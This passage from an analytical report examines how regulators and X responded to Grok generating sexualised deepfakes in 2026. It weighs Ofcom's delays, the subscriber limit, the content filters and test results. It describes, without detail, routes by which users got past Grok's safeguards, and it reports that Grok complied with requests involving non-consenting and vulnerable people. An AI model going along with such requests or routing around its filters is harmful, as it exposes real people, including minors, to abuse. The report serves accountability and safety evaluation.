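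Ofcom replied in February that such investigations "take time – typically months". It said a fair process was essential if its decisions were to "stick", and that it could not give a running commentary on a live case. It also pointed out that it had been one of the first regulators in the world to act. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, two weeks after Ofcom.

Ofcom started quickly, opening a formal investigation a week after it first contacted X. The delay since then is harder to defend. Almost eleven months later, Ofcom had not published even a provisional view. X's right to respond does not fully explain this, because X's main chance to respond comes after the provisional notice. Ofcom may need the time to establish how Grok worked and what X knew, but it has not said why the case is taking so long.

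Critics can also point to Ofcom's record on fines. By October it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Act, totalling more than £7 million, but only two providers had paid, a combined £135,000. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, gave these figures in a letter of 6 October to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*). He wrote that most of the early cases involved small overseas services, and that larger companies were more likely to pay and to have British assets that Ofcom could pursue. That is probably true of X, though Ofcom has yet to fine it under the Act.

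The committee had asked how Parliament could strengthen the court orders that Ofcom can seek. To get an interim order, Ofcom must currently show that a company is likely to be breaking the law and that the potential harm is too serious to wait for the investigation to finish. Griffiths said this takes about as much evidence as a full order. He suggested letting Ofcom apply once it has grounds to suspect a breach, if the case is urgent and there is a risk of serious harm. He also suggested allowing orders against services that have stopped breaking the law but could easily start again.

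Going through the courts would still be slow, so Griffiths raised the possibility of a new power for Ofcom itself to require a company to act during an investigation. With that power, Ofcom might have ordered X to suspend image editing in the first week of January, though this would not have shortened the investigation.

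## Did limiting the tool to subscribers work as a safeguard?

The subscriber limit cut the number of images the Grok account posted, probably by a lot. But subscribers could still get sexualised pictures of real people, and there is little evidence that the limit helped anyone identify or punish those who did. The limit's effect is hard to separate from that of a filter on sexualised edits, which xAI says it applied to the account on the same day.

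### How far the number of images fell

Conger and colleagues charted the Grok account's images day by day and reported that the limit had "significantly" reduced their number, without giving a percentage. Data from AI Forensics allow a rough estimate. Verified users, most of whom pay for X, accounted for 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. The limit therefore shut out the users responsible for about 78% of the images, and the total would have fallen by about that much if subscribers carried on as before and few other users signed up.

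Even so, subscribers' 22% share would have come to some 108,000 images a day during the surge, about three times what the account had been posting for all users before Musk's posts of 31 December. The true figure may have been quite different, since subscribers' share could have changed during the surge and interest may have been fading by 9 January.

Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics told WIRED that the prompts and results after the restriction were of the same kind, "just fewer than before", as quoted in The Daily Dot's *This is actually worse*.

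xAI told Canada's privacy regulator that, in addition to the limit, it stopped the Grok account on 8 January from answering prompts that would produce sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada reported this in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses. X did not announce the block until 14 January, but its statement said that the measures were already in place, which is consistent with the 8 January date.

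If xAI's date is correct, the filter was weak at first, because Bouchaud still saw the same kinds of result after the limit began. It seems to have improved within days. By 13–14 January, fewer than 10% of the images that AI Forensics sampled showed people in minimal clothing, down from about half at the turn of the year. The limit cannot explain much of that change unless subscribers requested very different images from other users.

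The filter appears to have mattered more than the subscriber limit. Of every 100 images the account posted around New Year, about 53 showed someone in minimal clothing. If subscribers asked for the same mix of pictures as everyone else, shutting out free users would have left about 12 of these. A filter that cut their share to 10%, with free users still allowed in, would have left about five, alongside the other 47 images. Part of the fall may reflect a craze dying down, so these numbers only indicate what each change could have done.

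X itself reported a much smaller reduction, telling the Privacy Commissioner of Canada in March that all its measures together had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The commissioner replied that it was unclear what total X had halved, and therefore how many sexualised deepfakes Grok was still making. X may have counted only images that broke its own rules, or started counting after the peak.

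### What subscribers could still make

The limit did not change the model. Bouchaud told WIRED that subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images without their consent, according to The Daily Dot. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that people could still generate and share such images on X after the companies' first round of measures. Henry Ajder, the deepfakes expert, told Nolan that the limit was "a blunt instrument" and that "a month's subscription is not a robust solution".

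The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British nonprofit that investigates abuses using publicly available data, checked the remaining safeguards on 9 January. Within 15 minutes, its analysts found two methods people were using to create child sexual abuse material with Grok, according to CIR's *Grok'd*. CIR reported both to X, but both were still in use when it published its findings. It also found that the Grok website, which the limit did not cover, would generate nudified images of people, including minors, without requiring a login, a bank card or proof of age.

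According to the Canadian findings, the restriction on requests to the Grok account did not apply to the "Edit image" button because clicking it sent the user to standalone Grok, which did the editing.

X and xAI told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had deliberately circumvented their safeguards by using innocent-looking words. Some people probably did, but this cannot explain most of the abuse. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked. CIR collected 1,625 abusive requests from one hour on 7 January, and more than half contained similar or repeated language whose only purpose was nudification and degradation.

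CIR searched by keyword, which tends to make the requests look more alike than they were. Still, software can easily detect wording this repetitive. X could have blocked the most common requests from all users when it imposed the limit, or well before, without taking the image tools away from anyone.

### Whether payment made abusers accountable

*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the limit was meant to prevent anonymous users from abusing the tool. CIR, although critical of X, made the fullest case for this approach. Paying users are easier to identify, and banned users will find it harder to return if every new account needs billing information. X could use that information to track misuse, remove access and, where appropriate, help the authorities.

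CIR acknowledged that X accepts some anonymous payments, but thought that even these would put off casual users. It also said that without effective safeguards, a payment requirement would simply monetise abuse. Refuge, too, had acknowledged that the limit might improve traceability.

CIR's own data only partly support the argument. Its analysts suspected that people were opening new accounts to avoid being held responsible, but only six of the 20 most prolific requesters had joined X in 2025. They also found at least a rough location for 16 of the 20 without billing records. X has far more information about its users than outside researchers do, so it could presumably have started with its heaviest users whether or not they paid. Only one of the 20 appeared to be in the UK, so British police would have struggled to reach most of them even with a name and a card number.

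Ajder doubted that billing details would do much to identify offenders, telling Nolan that people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods. He also called the logic "reactive", because the details could help identify offenders only after Grok had made the image. This weakness was especially serious for the Grok account, which published each picture as soon as it was ready.

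Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator who has a child with Musk, told Nolan that the limit was "not effective at all" and that many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users. Users had turned pictures from her X profile into explicit images, some of which she said depicted her as a minor. The limit left victims to report the abuse and the police to track down those responsible. St. Clair also said that after she spoke out, X removed her verified status without telling her or refunding her subscription.

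The figures from AI Forensics support St. Clair's main point. Before the limit, verified users requested more than a fifth of the account's images, and X already had payment details for most of those users. Many of the images were harmless, and some people may have held back for fear of being traced. But if subscribers' requests were similar to everyone else's, many people asked for sexualised pictures from accounts linked to their own bank cards.

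xAI had relied on similar reasoning before. Its privacy assessment of Grok, described by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, noted that the company restricted how many queries people could submit without logging in. The idea was that anyone misusing Grok would then probably be doing so from an account that xAI could identify and block.

The same assessment treated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk and did not address the possibility that large numbers of people might request them. Tracing offenders can work against a few persistent abusers but is much less practical in a surge like January's, when thousands of people were asking Grok for images.

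There is some evidence that X punished users, but none that the subscriber limit helped it do so. X told the commissioner that it had suspended accounts for repeated or egregious violations, including prompting the Grok account for certain kinds of content, and had reported some to law enforcement. The published findings do not give the number of suspensions or police reports, or mention payment records.

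By 6 March, X had reportedly removed 126 posts containing CSAM or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada, where it had about 8.8 million daily users. That is a small number for a surge of this size, though it excludes anything X removed without a report from Canada. If British police have struggled to get information from X, billing details have been of little use to them, although they are best placed to act on those details.

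### How the content block differed

In addition to limiting who could use the image tool, X restricted which images it could produce. In an announcement quoted by Kapoor, X said the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, anywhere in the world and for all users, including paying subscribers. In places where such images are illegal, X would also stop all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, through either the Grok account or the Grok tab on X.

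The location-based part was broader because it covered new images as well as edits, and a private route as well as the public one. It applied in the UK, where people who tried to make such pictures received a short refusal, according to TechSpot. X said it was complying with a law against creating non-consensual deepfakes, but it was already blocking the images in the UK about three weeks before that offence took effect on 6 February.

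The announcement did not mention standalone Grok. xAI later told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that on 14 January it had extended the Grok account's protections to the Grok tab and standalone Grok, for all users. Outside testing did not support this. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, tried Grok in the United States on 16 January and found that it would still strip people down to a bikini, in the standalone app and within the X app (*Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions*). Conger and colleagues wrote on 22 January that the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private.

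The block worked fairly well on the Grok account itself. Conger and colleagues found that the account now largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still produced pictures of women in some other close-fitting clothes. Any such filter has to separate acceptable from revealing clothing, and people will look for pictures that it only just allows.

Grok also has to judge whether the person in a picture is real. Musk has said it is supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. A model that allows some nudity needs a more reliable filter than one that always refuses it.

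SWGfL, the British online safety charity, wrote in *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal* that these were "not trivial measures" but that protection was again arriving after the abuse. The same complaint applies to the subscriber limit. X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they had started their crisis protocol on 28 December, but they took more than ten days to introduce any of the main technical measures. The commissioner considered this too slow.

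### Tests after both changes

The best-known tests of Grok took place while X was introducing the content block or afterwards. They measure the combined effect of the subscriber limit and the block, and provide little evidence about the limit alone.

On 19 January AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The content included deepfakes of political figures, and images of people who appeared to be minors, which AI Forensics referred to the French authorities and to a French organisation that handles CSAM reports. Desmarais reported for Euronews Next, in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, that users could avoid the restrictions on X by using standalone Grok.

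These conversations prove that people were still making such material. They do not show how common it was, because AI Forensics does not explain in its brief how it selected them, and some of the nudity may have been of imaginary adults, which xAI's rules allow. On 20 January, Grok refused a Euronews Next prompt for a sexual image. One refusal is also weak evidence, but it suggests that the results depended on how the prompt was worded or how the user accessed Grok.

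Reuters ran a more controlled test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Nine reporters in the US and the UK gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They invented background stories in which the person pictured had not consented. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

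| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round in January, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round came from a change to the model, a policy change or chance. With so few prompts, chance is a reasonable explanation.

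Across the two rounds, 24 attempts produced no sexualised image of the person, but Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven of them. In others it gave no answer, returned a generic error or made a picture of somebody else.

The reporters also ran identical or nearly identical prompts through OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. This shows that a general-purpose chatbot could refuse these requests in January 2026, and that the three companies had achieved this without charging people for access.

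The Independent notes that Grok's public account was no longer producing "the same flood" of sexualised images, as AI Forensics and the Times also found. The article does not specify which route the reporters used. A reporter based in London obtained sexualised images of a male colleague, so either the reporter used standalone Grok or the location-based block failed in the UK. The first round of prompts also began on the day X announced the block, so some may have been sent before it was fully working.

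### The extension to standalone Grok

Two months later, xAI extended the subscriber limit to standalone Grok. Reports in March 2026 said it had closed Grok Imagine, its tool for making images and videos, to non-subscribers. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada broadly confirms this but describes a less complete change. xAI said it had banned non-subscribers from generating images and videos in the Imagine tab, but had only limited how much they could generate in the Chat tab.

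This closed much of the gap that the January limit had left. It probably reduced the amount of abusive material that non-paying users made, but nobody has published a measurement. xAI could not give the commissioner a breakdown of harmful deepfakes made with standalone Grok because it had no reliable way to produce one. It also supplied no figures showing that its earlier measures had worked on standalone Grok. Without a count from before the change, even xAI would find it hard to show an improvement.

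xAI told the commissioner about other new measures at the same time, including better detection of requests to remove clothing and of images of minors. In findings published on 11 June, the commissioner accepted that the companies now had "a layered set of safeguards" but said they had not demonstrated that these were effective. The commissioner had recommended that they suspend Grok Imagine until they could do so. They refused, saying that a suspension was not warranted, but agreed to annual independent audits and to quarterly reports with statistics on how well the safeguards were working.

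Also in June, WIRED found that Grok's website was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, including fully explicit videos made with Grok Imagine, according to IBTimes UK. This shows that xAI failed to remove material. It is weaker evidence about the safeguards on new images, because people may have made some of the videos before xAI tightened those safeguards.

No outside group appears to have published a comparable test of Grok in the second half of 2026. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (23 November 2026) reported that two Democratic state attorneys general were suing several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images. The allegations are not new test results, but the lawsuits could force the companies to disclose internal figures. The reports promised to the Canadian commissioner should also contain such figures,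 though the commissioner may not publish them.
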